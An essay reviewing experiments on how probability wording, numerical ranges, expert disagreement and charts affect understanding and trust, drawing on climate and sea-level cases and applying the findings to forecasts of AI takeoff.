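Suppose two people think there is a 20% chance that a river will flood. One says a flood is unlikely, and the other says there is a small chance of one. "Unlikely" makes listeners think about the flood not happening, while "a small chance" makes them think about it happening. Psychologists call this property of a phrase its directionality.

Having people finish a sentence can show whether a phrase makes them think of reasons an event would happen or reasons it wouldn't. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the first, 301 UK residents completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…" with either "It is close to the river" or "It is far from the river". They also judged what probability the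 phrase conveyed. Next, they imagined a scientist using the phrase about a 3°C rise in temperature during a televised discussion, and said whether this scientist agreed with the others. Finally, they looked at a graph of sea-level projections and picked a rise that the phrase would fit.

| Phrase | Average probability | Gave a reason against the flood | Thought the scientist disagreed | Picked a rise outside the projections |
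| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 53% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 35% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 22% | 23% |

The probabilities are almost the same, but the other columns differ. In the second experiment, with 481 people, "unlikely" conveyed a slightly higher probability than "a small possibility" (24% against 19%), yet 97% of people completed the "unlikely" sentence with a reason not to expect the flood, compared with 20% for "a small possibility". Most participants understood the graph, but those who did were just as likely as those who didn't to match "unlikely" with a sea-level rise that none of the models had produced.

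"Unlikely" can suggest that scientists disagree because people often use the word to contradict someone. In earlier work that Juanchich and Teigen cite, speakers tended to call a 30% probability "unlikely" after somebody else had said 50%, and "a chance" after somebody else had said 10%. A listener who hears only "unlikely" may therefore suppose that someone else has given a higher probability.

In the fifth experiment, 802 people read a statement from the IPCC about warming reaching 3°C and estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree with it. With "unlikely" they said 42 on average, with "a small probability" 59, and with "a 10–33% probability" 62. Numbers, in other words, worked much like the positive phrase. Turning the sentence round didn't help: "It is likely that global warming will not reach 3°C" got 40. (In another experiment, a "likely" statement without the "not" did raise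 perceived agreement, but it still left the extreme outcome out of view.)

The effect has limits. In the fifth experiment, the wording had no detectable effect on people's concern, though "a small probability" did raise concern in the sixth. Wording also had little effect there on perceived agreement when the projected warming was greater than people expected, and the results were weaker for rainfall than for temperature. Juanchich and colleagues tested members of the British public, so policymakers may react differently. The researchers still think "unlikely" suits claims that lack support and that readers can safely set aside, such as the claim that current climate change is natural.

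### Which mistake the words encourage

The 2020 paper tested whether the difference in wording changes what people do. Fifty-five people from a university's participant pool played landslide experts who read a forecast and decided whether to evacuate an area. Each made 48 decisions, half with the IPCC's phrases and half with positive ones such as "a small probability".

Evacuating earned 20 points if the landslide came and cost 5 if it didn't. Staying cost 50 points if the landslide came and nothing otherwise. If the probability of a landslide is p, the average results are:

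Evacuate: 20p − 5(1 − p) = 25p − 5

Stay: −50p

Evacuating is better when 75p is more than 5, that is, when the risk p is above about 7%. A player who wanted points should have evacuated at a 10% risk, which the IPCC would call "very unlikely".

Players failed to evacuate before a landslide in 11% of decisions with the IPCC's phrases and 6% with the positive ones, but needless evacuations rose from 17% to 31%. With the positive phrases, players made more mistakes in total but earned more points, because a needless evacuation lost them few points.

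The better wording therefore depends on the stakes. If participants had lost 50 points for a needless evacuation and only 5 for a missed landslide, the positive phrases would have lowered their scores. Participants rated the IPCC's phrases as more useful for deciding, but they trusted the positive phrases more and, with them, blamed the forecaster less when things went wrong. The study was small, and its game left out much of what a real evacuation involves. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that either wording is a neutral default.

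### A 10% chance of takeoff within a year

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year. On the IPCC scale, this just qualifies as "very unlikely". If listeners resemble the people in the 2009 experiment, about half of them will take "very unlikely" to mean a chance of one in three or more.

Readers who take "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the forecaster intended could still dismiss the possibility. The directionality experiments suggest that the phrase would make them think of reasons why it won't happen, and perhaps imagine that the forecaster was rebutting someone with wilder views.

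Applying these results to AI takeoff is an extrapolation, because the experiments described here used sentences about climate, landslides, floods and a school exam. The results might not fully apply. Wording had less effect on perceived agreement when the projected warming exceeded people's expectations, and superintelligence within a year probably far exceeds most people's expectations.

Juanchich and Teigen worry that "unlikely" gives a false impression that climate scientists disagree, but takeoff forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Erdil do disagree. If someone says "There is a 10% chance of takeoff within a year", listeners may assume that most experts would agree with the figure, as they did with the IPCC's numerical statement. Saying "I put it at 10%, and some of my colleagues put it much higher" avoids that impression.

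Words such as "likely" are harder to interpret when the event is vague. In the 2009 experiment, people took "likely" to mean a higher probability when it described the "most extreme" hot and cold nights than when it described a four-metre rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways, so vagueness may not be the whole explanation, but Budescu and colleagues recommended defining the event as precisely as possible before attaching a probability to it. Someone who hears "A fast takeoff is unlikely" has to guess what "fast" means, where takeoff starts and ends, and what probability "unlikely" stands for, and two people could disagree about all three without realizing it.

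### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

One-sided numerical bounds also have a direction. If the probability of an event is between 50% and 70%, "more than 50%" and "less than 70%" are both true. The psychologists Sigrid Møyner Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen found that "more than" draws attention to the event happening, while "less than" draws attention to it not happening, even though 70 is the larger number.

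Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gave a one-sided bound, stating that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version. Brinsa, who quotes both versions, writes that the private one gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

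METR worked through the private figures and found that one important indicator was 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording would be true of 1.2 as well as 1.97. The difference matters because two is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. A company at 1.2 is still well below the threshold, while one at 1.97 may already have crossed it without being able to tell.

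Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the bound without the central estimate. It reported on 14 August that research was significantly faster but that Anthropic did not yet believe it was twice as fast. Readers of that story would have had no reason to think that research was close to doubling its speed. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

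Anthropic accurately told the public that its best guess was below two, and hinted with the word "yet" that this could change, but it left out how close to two the guess was. With only a few more words, it could have said "Slightly less than twice as fast on our best estimate, and possibly more."

METR's own wording has this problem too. "Plausible" isn't on the IPCC's scale, and one reader might take it to mean 10% and another 60%, much as Kent's colleagues disagreed about "serious possibility". METR also said that it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3, which was loose enough that Mowshowitz shortened it to "CI ~1.3x-3x", as if it were a confidence interval.

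A whole argument can depend on words such as "unlikely". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive form of misalignment (roughly, harmful aims) that the company doesn't know about. The headings of the four supporting claims use "unlikely" twice and "somewhat unlikely" twice. Several independent reasons to think something somewhat unlikely can add up to a strong case against it. To check whether these four claims do, a reader would need to know roughly what probability each phrase stands for and how much the claims rest on the same evidence.

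## Does showing a wide range cost trust, and which formats are understood?

Most experiments suggest that a numerical range makes readers slightly less sure of the number but barely changes their trust in whoever gave it, though forecasters often fear that a wide range will make them look incompetent. Vague admissions of uncertainty damage trust more, and so can disagreement between experts. Takeoff forecasts tend to involve both. People also like precise answers and sometimes prefer them to correct ones.

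### A near miss beats a wide hit

*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which people ranked estimates of uncertain quantities. The same authors' *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997) describes one of these studies. Participants saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the right answer was 159. 90% said 140–150 was the better estimate, although only 50–300 contained the right answer.

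Yaniv and Foster think people trade accuracy against informativeness. To score accuracy, they divide the error by the width of the range:

(true value − midpoint) / width

For the estimate 140–150, this is (159 − 145) / 10, or 1.4. For 50–300, it is (159 − 175) / 250, or about −0.06. Closer to zero is better, so the wide estimate scores much better on accuracy, but it is nearly useless. Similarly, a forecast that inflation will be between 2% and 20% will probably be right, but it won't help anyone choose a mortgage.

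Timing makes this worse, because listeners can tell at once whether a forecast is informative but have to wait to find out whether it is accurate. With takeoff the wait could be many years, while someone who says "eighteen months" benefits from sounding precise today.

People who produce estimates also seem to feel this pull. In Yaniv and Foster's 1997 studies, students answered 42 general-knowledge questions. One group was told to give ranges they were 95% sure of, but these contained the truth only 43% of the time. The typical student's ranges would have had to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Another group, told to answer as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, gave ranges that were not significantly narrower.

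Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who were free to be as vague as they liked often gave answers more precise than they were confident in, particularly when they knew little. When "don't know" was an option, they could use it to avoid choosing between an informative answer and one they were confident in. Takeoff forecasters face much the same choice. If they have no answer that is both informative and safe, the easy options are to be falsely precise or to say "nobody knows".

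The United Nations result is weaker evidence about trust. Participants already knew the answer, so they could see that the narrow estimate missed by only nine. People hearing a takeoff forecast can't check it that way. Someone can also prefer a narrow estimate without thinking less of the person who gave a wide one.

### What a range does to trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence on trust itself. It reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

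In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming since 1880. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Trust in the people who wrote the report was, in the same order, 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19.

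Pooling the four online experiments gives these changes, compared with giving the figure alone:

| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Figure with a range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Figure with a sentence saying it is uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The units are standard deviations. A drop of 0.15 moves a reader from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile, and a drop of 0.55 to about the 29th. The −0.03 is indistinguishable from zero. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since a person who had never thought about errors in unemployment statistics has just learned that they exist.

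Those ranges were narrow, but the third experiment included a much wider one. Participants read in a news-style article that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, and one group saw the range "between 17,000 and 215,000" beside that number. Their trust in the number hardly fell, even though the top of the range was more than twelve times the bottom. Trust in the number dropped by about half a point on the seven-point scale in another group, which saw the range without the 116,000. No format significantly reduced trust in the civil servants responsible. If this holds for takeoff, a forecaster who gives a wide range should put a central estimate next to it.

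The fourth experiment used migration figures, a more contested subject. Again, only the sentence stating that the number was uncertain significantly lowered trust in it, and people's attitudes to immigration didn't change how they reacted. Adding "around" or "estimated" to a figure didn't significantly lower trust, but readers didn't notice that the figure was uncertain.

On the BBC site, readers who saw that unemployment was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" found the figure slightly more uncertain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. The respondents had chosen to answer a survey about a labour-market story and already thought highly of the statisticians.

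*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw "range between 10% and 34%". The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in the source. Stating that the number was uncertain without quantifying the uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12.

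Their second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, comes closer to forecasting. Half the participants read about the past week's deaths and half read a prediction for the coming week. The prediction was 591 deaths a day, and some of those who read it also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. People considered the prediction more uncertain than the current figure but did not trust it less. Showing a range had no significant effect on trust in either figure.

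Some of these results may have a different explanation: readers skim over ranges, and a range they don't take in can't reduce their trust much. People who saw "371 to 1081" rated the prediction as no more uncertain than people who saw 591 alone. In van der Bles's second experiment, halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed, possibly because readers had nothing to compare it with. People did respond to the width in Budescu's 2009 experiment, which asked them directly for their own lowest and highest values. Takeoff forecasters need readers to notice the width, which probably means adding something like "that is a very wide range, because we don't know which model is right". These experiments don't show how such a sentence would affect trust.

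Reviews of the wider literature find that communicating uncertainty does not reduce trust in the source. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust, and 23 of the studies individually showed no effect. The reviewers criticise most of the studies for using fictitious situations with no real communicator. They also note that the control messages varied, since some claimed certainty while others left uncertainty out.

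Even if showing a range doesn't change average trust, a forecaster with a large audience will reach some people who trust them more for it and others who trust them less. A 2019 review from van der Bles's group, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes older research by the risk researcher Branden Johnson in which 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

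People can trust a forecaster without acting on the forecast. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) describes two randomised trials, in Norway and the United States, in which participants read about evidence that wearing glasses might protect against COVID-19. Reporting the uncertainty or the margin of error made people less likely to say they would wear glasses, which is sensible if glasses might do nothing. A takeoff forecaster who reports uncertainty could similarly keep an audience's trust but make them less interested in preparing.

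### When scientists say that some of it is unpredictable

The ranges discussed so far put limits on what was unknown, but in deep uncertainty, forecasters can't be sure of the limits either. The social psychologist Lauren Howe and colleagues came closest to testing this situation in a 2019 study of sea-level predictions.

Stanford researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. According to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), everyone read that scientists expected the oceans to rise about four feet over the next hundred years. A second group also read that the rise could be as much as seven feet, and a third that it could be as little as one foot or as much as seven. Half of each group then read that storm surge, the sea water that storms drive inland, could make the effects "worse in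 unpredictable ways".

Without the storm-surge passage, giving both limits increased the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points compared with the single estimate. Howe also reports in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that people who saw both limits considered sea-level rise a more serious problem. This shows that a range can make people take a threat more seriously, which matters for communicating about takeoff.

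Among people who had seen both limits, high trust was almost 13 points lower when they also read the few sentences about storms. That put it 4.9 points below the level for the single estimate alone. The results did not depend on education or political party.

The experiment doesn't quite support the conclusion that the public punishes scientists for admitting that something can't be predicted. Giesbrecht reports in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts* that the passage with this admission made no difference to people who had read the single estimate or only the worst case. If the admission itself had been the problem, those groups should have reacted too.

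The passage also contained much more than an admission. It said that storms would become more intense and that surges as high as 20 feet would suddenly flood cities along hundreds of miles of coast. Howe's team suspected that trust fell because this emphasised the worst case. It may also have undermined the limits. A reader who has just learned that the sea could rise by seven feet at most, and then reads about 20 feet of water, may wonder what the seven was for. (The two figures measure different things, but the reader has to work that out.)

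For takeoff, the equivalent would be saying "between six months and thirty years, with a median of four" and then "but our model could be wrong in ways we can't foresee". The second statement is true of every takeoff model, and omitting it would be a form of false precision. It might be better to include model error in the range itself. Lifland did something like this when he moved his dates to allow for mistakes he couldn't name. He could then tell an audience "I have made this range wider than my model's, because the model may be wrong", which would quantify the doubt. Howe's results make this look promising, but they come from a single 2013 survey on a different subject.

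### Unsure together, or sure and opposed

People tend to dislike hearing one forecaster say that takeoff will last one year and another say twenty. They tend to dislike it less when both forecasters say between one and twenty years, though the span of possibilities is roughly the same.

In three studies, Smithson (1999), *Conflict aversion*, found that people generally preferred two vague messages that agreed over two conflicting messages that were just as informative, even when the sources were equally believable. People also considered the conflicting sources less credible. Smithson (2015), *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, reports that several later studies found the same general preference.

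This makes some sense. Two forecasters who say "one to twenty years" can both be right, but if one says one year and the other says twenty, at least one is badly wrong, and the listener may be unable to tell which. The listener might also suspect bias or incompetence, which would be less of a worry if both said they weren't sure.

The preference for vagueness over conflict has limits. When the outcome was bad, Smithson's participants were almost evenly split between the two. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants chose between a small certain sum and a larger uncertain one. It made no detectable difference whether the uncertainty came from sources who disagreed, such as 25% against 75%, or from a range of 25% to 75%. Participants strongly avoided conflict only when they had to choose directly between a conflict and a range. Someone who hears about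 disputed takeoff forecasts on the news usually has no agreed range to compare them with, and may treat the dispute as a range.

Disagreement also tends to do the most harm in science communication more broadly. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Most of the harmful effects on credibility or belief came from experiments that portrayed scientists or evidence as conflicting, and these portrayals never helped. Numerical ranges and probabilities either helped or had no effect.

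Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, reviewed 43 articles and found a smaller contrast between disagreement and technical uncertainty, Gustafson and Rice's term for ranges and probabilities. Both had slight negative effects on attitudes (0.12 standard deviations for disagreement and 0.15 for technical uncertainty), and neither affected credibility. So disagreement may do some harm, but perhaps not much more than other kinds of uncertainty.

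On the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, I'd rather a forecaster began with what Erdil and Kokotajlo share and then explained why they differ: "Both think the chance is high enough to need a plan. They disagree about whether it is more likely than not, because they disagree about how far AI can speed up its own improvement." This gives listeners a reason for the disagreement other than incompetence. "Experts put the chance between 20% and a little over 50%" would cover both forecasters, but it hides that they have different theories, and that evidence about how strongly AI improves AI could show one of them to be much closer to the truth.

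### Telling friends about a distribution

In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord published an essay arguing that people should plan for a wide range of dates for transformative AI. A reader replied that most people find it hard to think in distributions, and asked what to tell friends who weren't statistically minded. The reader had tried saying "I really don't know but it could well be between 2030 and 2040", but people seemed to find this vague and unhelpful.

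Ord said he didn't yet know the best way. He thought the reader's sentence was pretty good but suggested a slightly different one, in which the leading forecasters "can't rule out" transformative AI before 2030 and consider it probable before 2040. The reader thought this would suit policymakers better than friends.

Ord's version is better because it describes in words where each of its two dates falls on the distribution, so a listener can plan for both. The original gives a window without saying how likely an earlier or later date is. The phrase "can't rule out" is too vague, though, because it could mean 2% or 40%. It would badly understate the AI Futures Project's November forecast, which gave AI at least a 35% chance of matching top experts before 2028 if companies don't deliberately slow down.

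Giving numbers would fix this. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 25% chance of happening before 2030 and a 70% chance before 2040 can say "about one in four before 2030, and seven in ten before 2040". The forecast also has to name the event. For takeoff, it would give probabilities for the length of time between two named milestones instead of for dates.

Another participant suggested giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, since American colleges already report the range of the middle half of their students' test scores and families seem to manage with it. The reader guessed that for more than 90% of people a third number would only add confusion. Neither had data to support their view. Van der Bles's third experiment supports keeping a central estimate beside the range, but it measured trust rather than understanding.

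The same discussion included one of Kokotajlo's forecasts restated by American presidential term: a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. These figures are probably out of date, but the format is attractive. Readers don't need to understand percentiles, they can see how much of the probability lies in the distant future, and the periods matter to the people who have to act.

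### Frequencies and charts

People often find "3 in 10" easier to picture than 30%, but the phrase doesn't specify what the ten are. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues showed that this matters in *"A 30% chance of rain tomorrow"* (2005), a survey of pedestrians in five cities. The standard meaning of the forecast is that three in ten days like today are followed by a day with rain. Most people chose this meaning only in New York. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the day.

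In a forecast about AI takeoff, "3 in 10" could mean that something happens in three in ten runs of a model, that three in ten forecasters expect it, or that three in ten of the things to which this forecaster gives the same odds will happen. The first leaves out the chance that the model is wrong, and the second is just a poll. A forecaster who means the third should say "I'd give it a 3 in 10 chance".

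A quantile dot plot shows frequencies visually by dividing a distribution into equally likely outcomes, often 20 or 50, and drawing each one as a dot. A ten-dot plot of the imaginary takeoff model from earlier would have one dot before six months, five before four years and nine before thirty years. Readers can count dots instead of judging the area under a curve.

Michael Fernandes and colleagues tested these plots in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018). Participants decided when to leave for a bus and earned money for good decisions. With 50-dot plots they averaged 97% of the best possible payoff, about five percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted arrival time. The plots also led to better decisions than text descriptions of the uncertainty. This is the strongest evidence here that a format improves decisions,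 but the participants made many similar decisions and saw how they turned out, which people can't do with AI takeoff.

Charts that show a widening band are riskier. The US National Hurricane Center has long published a cone showing where the centre of a storm may go, traditionally sized so that the centre stays inside about two-thirds of the time. The cone widens because forecasts further ahead are less certain, but many people read it differently. *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida* (Kenneth Broad and colleagues, 2007) reported that some residents took it for the area in danger and felt safe outside it. Ian Ruginski and colleagues found in 2016 that the cone led viewers to think the storm itself would grow, much more than a display of many possible tracks did.

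A fan chart, which surrounds a central line with bands of fading colour, has a similar shape. The Bank of England used fan charts for its inflation forecasts for decades. In a 2024 review for the Bank, the economist Ben Bernanke recommended dropping them, partly because the public took little notice of them. In small focus groups described in the 2019 review, even a simple confidence interval on a graph of the benefits of breast-cancer screening confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information. Women with more education were more willing to accept it.

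A fan chart of AI capabilities would widen to the right. Some viewers would probably read the widening as AI becoming more dangerous, or the upper edge as the fastest possible takeoff. Both mistakes are harder to make with separate dots or curves, though people can give too much weight to the particular curves drawn.

### From unemployment figures to takeoff

Nearly all this research concerns quantities that somebody will eventually measure, such as unemployment or next week's deaths. Distance in time may not matter much by itself, since predictions did no worse than current figures in Kerr's experiment, and Howe's range raised trust even though it was a forecast for a century ahead. The more serious difference is that takeoff ranges come from disputed models and personal judgment.

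There is little evidence on how to communicate deep uncertainty. According to *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022), little is known about how people react to deeper, more subjective uncertainty, such as doubts about the quality of the evidence. *Communicating projection uncertainty and ambiguity in sea level assessment* describes the research on how to present uncertain sea-level projections as limited and unsystematic. *Paper Summary* by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, notes that van der Bles did not test stating probabilities for beliefs, as in "I put it at 30%."

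Takeoff forecasters also differ from the anonymous officials in these studies. Some work for AI companies and others campaign against them, and listeners may already have opinions about both. Listeners' prior beliefs about the subject may also matter. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) found that people whose beliefs already matched the evidence trusted it less when it came with uncertainty. Someone who is sure that a fast takeoff is coming might therefore distrust a wide range that a sceptic would welcome. This conflicts with van der Bles's migration experiment, where prior attitudes made no difference, although she measured general attitudes to immigration rather than agreement with the specific evidence presented.

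I suspect the ranking of the formats applies to takeoff better than the sizes of the effects do. A central estimate with a range did better than an unquantified admission of uncertainty for unemployment, migration and COVID-19, and I don't see an obvious reason why takeoff would reverse that. I am much less sure that people would still trust a forecast with a range from 2027 to 2085.

Most of these experiments also measured trust only once, just after people read the message, but takeoff forecasts change, sometimes by years within a few months. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Eleonore Batteux and colleagues tested how trust changes when a claim turns out to be wrong. Participants read an announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, given either as a single confident figure or as a range with an explanation of the uncertainty.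 They later learned that the vaccine was less effective than announced. Trust in the government representative generally fell, but less among people who had been told about the uncertainty from the start, according to the summary in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025).

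## How did climate assessments report ice-sheet collapse, which their models could not settle?

The IPCC has been publishing deeply uncertain forecasts of sea-level rise since 1990. It can calculate fairly well how far the sea will rise as water warms and expands and as mountain glaciers melt, but not how much Antarctica will add if parts of its ice sheet collapse. Early reports left collapse out as improbable, and later ones mentioned it in caveats that many readers missed. In 2021 the IPCC gave collapse a separate range and its own line on the main chart. Takeoff forecasters can borrow some of this design, but fast takeoff is a less remote possibility than ice-sheet collapse, and there is less evidence about it.

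Most of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it back. In 1978 John Mercer warned that warming threatened those shelves, and that there was no way to know whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces how the IPCC handled the danger. In its first three reports, the IPCC called a major collapse within the century "unlikely" (1990), of "low" likelihood (1995) and "very unlikely" (2001). New observations then made experts less sure, because they showed changes in the ice that existing models couldn't explain. By 2007 the IPCC would no longer say how likely faster ice flow was.

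### 18 to 59 centimetres

The IPCC (2007) gave a range of sea-level rise by the 2090s for each of six emissions scenarios. The lowest was 18 to 38 cm and the highest 26 to 59 cm, so people quoted "18 to 59 cm". The table labelled these figures a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The IPCC added in the text that the upper figures would be 10 to 20 cm higher if the contribution from ice flow grew in line with temperature, and that "larger values cannot be excluded". The table included best estimates and likely ranges for temperature but not for sea level, because the IPCC thought it understood ice flow too poorly.

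Many readers missed this. Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in the German delegation that negotiated the summary, described the confusion on the blog RealClimate (2007). Some articles reported that the IPCC had cut its upper figure from 88 cm, in the 2001 report, to 59 cm. But the older figure included 18 cm for uncertainty about land ice, and removing that leaves 70 cm. Ending in 2095 instead of 2100 lowers it to 65 cm, and using a 90% range instead of a 95% range lowers it to 62 cm. On comparable terms, the upper figure had fallen by about 3 cm rather than 29 cm. Some delegates asked the IPCC to publish a direct comparison, but the meeting decided that a detailed one would be too complicated.

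Rahmstorf estimated that faster ice flow could add 20 cm or more to the 59 cm, and that the hottest temperatures in the IPCC's own table could add about 15 cm, for a total of about 94 cm. The models had also underestimated past sea-level rise, and he thought a rise of more than a metre could not be ruled out. He wasn't neutral, since he had reached a similar conclusion in his own paper, but his comparison shows how easily people can mistake a change in what a range covers for a change in the forecast.

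The column heading was slightly misleading too. The range did include some accelerated ice flow, assumed to continue at its 1993–2003 rate, which added about 3 cm in the hottest scenario. The German delegation wanted to move this contribution from the table to the text, so that the table would contain only better-understood processes. Nobody supported the proposal, partly because the authors couldn't recalculate the numbers quickly.

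The IPCC's *3.2.1 21st century global changes*, part of the synthesis of the 2007 assessment, stated more bluntly that the upper values were "not to be considered upper bounds". Yet Pravettoni (2010), in *Global sea-level rise*, a graphic for the environmental centre GRID-Arendal, said that according to the IPCC, sea level "will vary from 18 cm to 59 cm by 2100". The next sentence mentioned the missing ice-sheet melt, but "will" had already made the range sound complete.

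It isn't clear how many planners made this mistake. Kopp and colleagues say only that the 2007 presentation "may have" led some users to plan with the quantified part alone. British and Dutch teams managed well, developing their own high-end scenarios and comparing them with the IPCC's figures plus its estimate for faster ice flow. People disagreed about the IPCC's decision at the time, and some called it courageous to withhold a likely range that the science couldn't support.

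### Likely ranges return

In 2013 the IPCC went back to giving likely ranges for sea-level rise. *IPCC sea-level rise scenarios not fit for purpose for high-risk coastal areas* (University of Southampton, 2015) reports that these ran from 28 to 98 cm by 2100 across the emissions scenarios. The IPCC suspected that the models shared errors, so it took the range containing the middle 90% of model results and gave it only about a 66% chance of containing the truth, but its summary explained this step in a footnote. Eli Lifland made a similar adjustment to his AI forecast for mistakes he couldn't name.

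The report also included the caveat that only the collapse of Antarctic ice resting below sea level could push the rise well above the likely range. The IPCC had medium confidence that this would add no more than "several tenths of a meter" this century. A study that asked specialists for their probabilities was available. According to *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* (Slangen, Palmer and colleagues), the IPCC left it out because nobody had documented the specialists' reasoning, so it couldn't trace the numbers to physical evidence. This made the main range easier to defend but excluded one of the few sources that covered what the models lacked.

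Kopp and colleagues looked at how eight national and regional assessments had interpreted the 2013 likely range:

| Chance that the true rise falls in the range | Assessments that read it this way |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | Canada, Connecticut, the Netherlands, North Carolina |
| 66–100% | Louisiana, Norway, Singapore |
| About 66%, as the authors intended | United Kingdom |

The second reading was reasonable, because it follows the IPCC's official definition of "likely". The 90% reading understates the risk of a rise above the top of the range. If the probability outside the range is split evenly between the two ends, that risk is 5% for a 90% range and 17% for a 66% range. Planners who used the first four assessments could therefore have mistaken a 17% risk for a 5% risk.

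Seven of the eight considered the possibility of collapse, but only four acknowledged the IPCC's caveat, and three of those four had an IPCC author on the team. The others relied on different sources. The sample is small, and nobody tested whether better wording would have helped. Still, specialists misread a range that was explained in a footnote, which is a bad sign because most readers of a takeoff forecast will be less careful.

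In a letter to *Science*, Church, Clark and colleagues, who had worked on the 2013 projections, complained that a news story and other media had made a different mistake by treating the top of the likely range as a worst case. They wrote that scientists couldn't yet give planners a precise upper limit.

The IPCC's *Special Report on the Ocean and Cryosphere in a Changing Climate* followed in 2019. With newer Antarctic models, its likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 under the highest emissions was 61 to 110 cm. It defined "likely range" exactly, as the 17th to the 83rd percentile. The report left a prominent model of collapsing ice cliffs out of its main projections because the model simulated too much surface melting, according to Slangen and colleagues. A chapter figure, however, showed the results of a newer survey of specialists. For the first time, the IPCC also explained who might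 want to look beyond the likely range. People planning something they could easily adapt later often prefer the likely range, while people deciding on critical infrastructure also consider higher figures.

### The 2021 solution

The 2021 report started from four ways of estimating how the ice sheets would respond to warming. Two used results from groups of ice-sheet models. A third used a single Antarctic model in which tall ice cliffs can collapse once they lose the ice shelves in front of them. The fourth used the survey of specialists. Each produced a probability distribution for sea level in 2100.

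To get its main range, the IPCC combined the two methods that used groups of models. Suppose that the 17th to 83rd percentiles run from 50 to 80 cm with one method and from 60 to 100 cm with the other. The combined range takes the lowest bottom and the highest top, which gives 50 to 100 cm. Both methods then agree that there is at least a 66% chance of a rise within it, and nobody has to decide which method deserves more weight. (Statisticians call the full version of this, which covers every percentile, a probability box.)

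The authors had medium confidence in the result. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* for 2021 gives these likely ranges, compared with the average sea level in 1995–2014:

| Emissions | Likely rise by 2100 |
| --- | --- |
| Very low | 28–55 cm |
| Low | 32–62 cm |
| Intermediate | 44–76 cm |
| Very high | 63–101 cm |

The IPCC then calculated a wider range that added the ice-cliff model and the survey of specialists. Evidence about collapsing ice cliffs was limited and researchers disagreed about it, so the IPCC had low confidence in this range and did not say how likely it was. It could produce the range only for low and very high emissions because no studies covered the scenarios in between. Current policies would lead to emissions between those two levels, so the wider range doesn't cover the scenarios many planners would most want it to cover.

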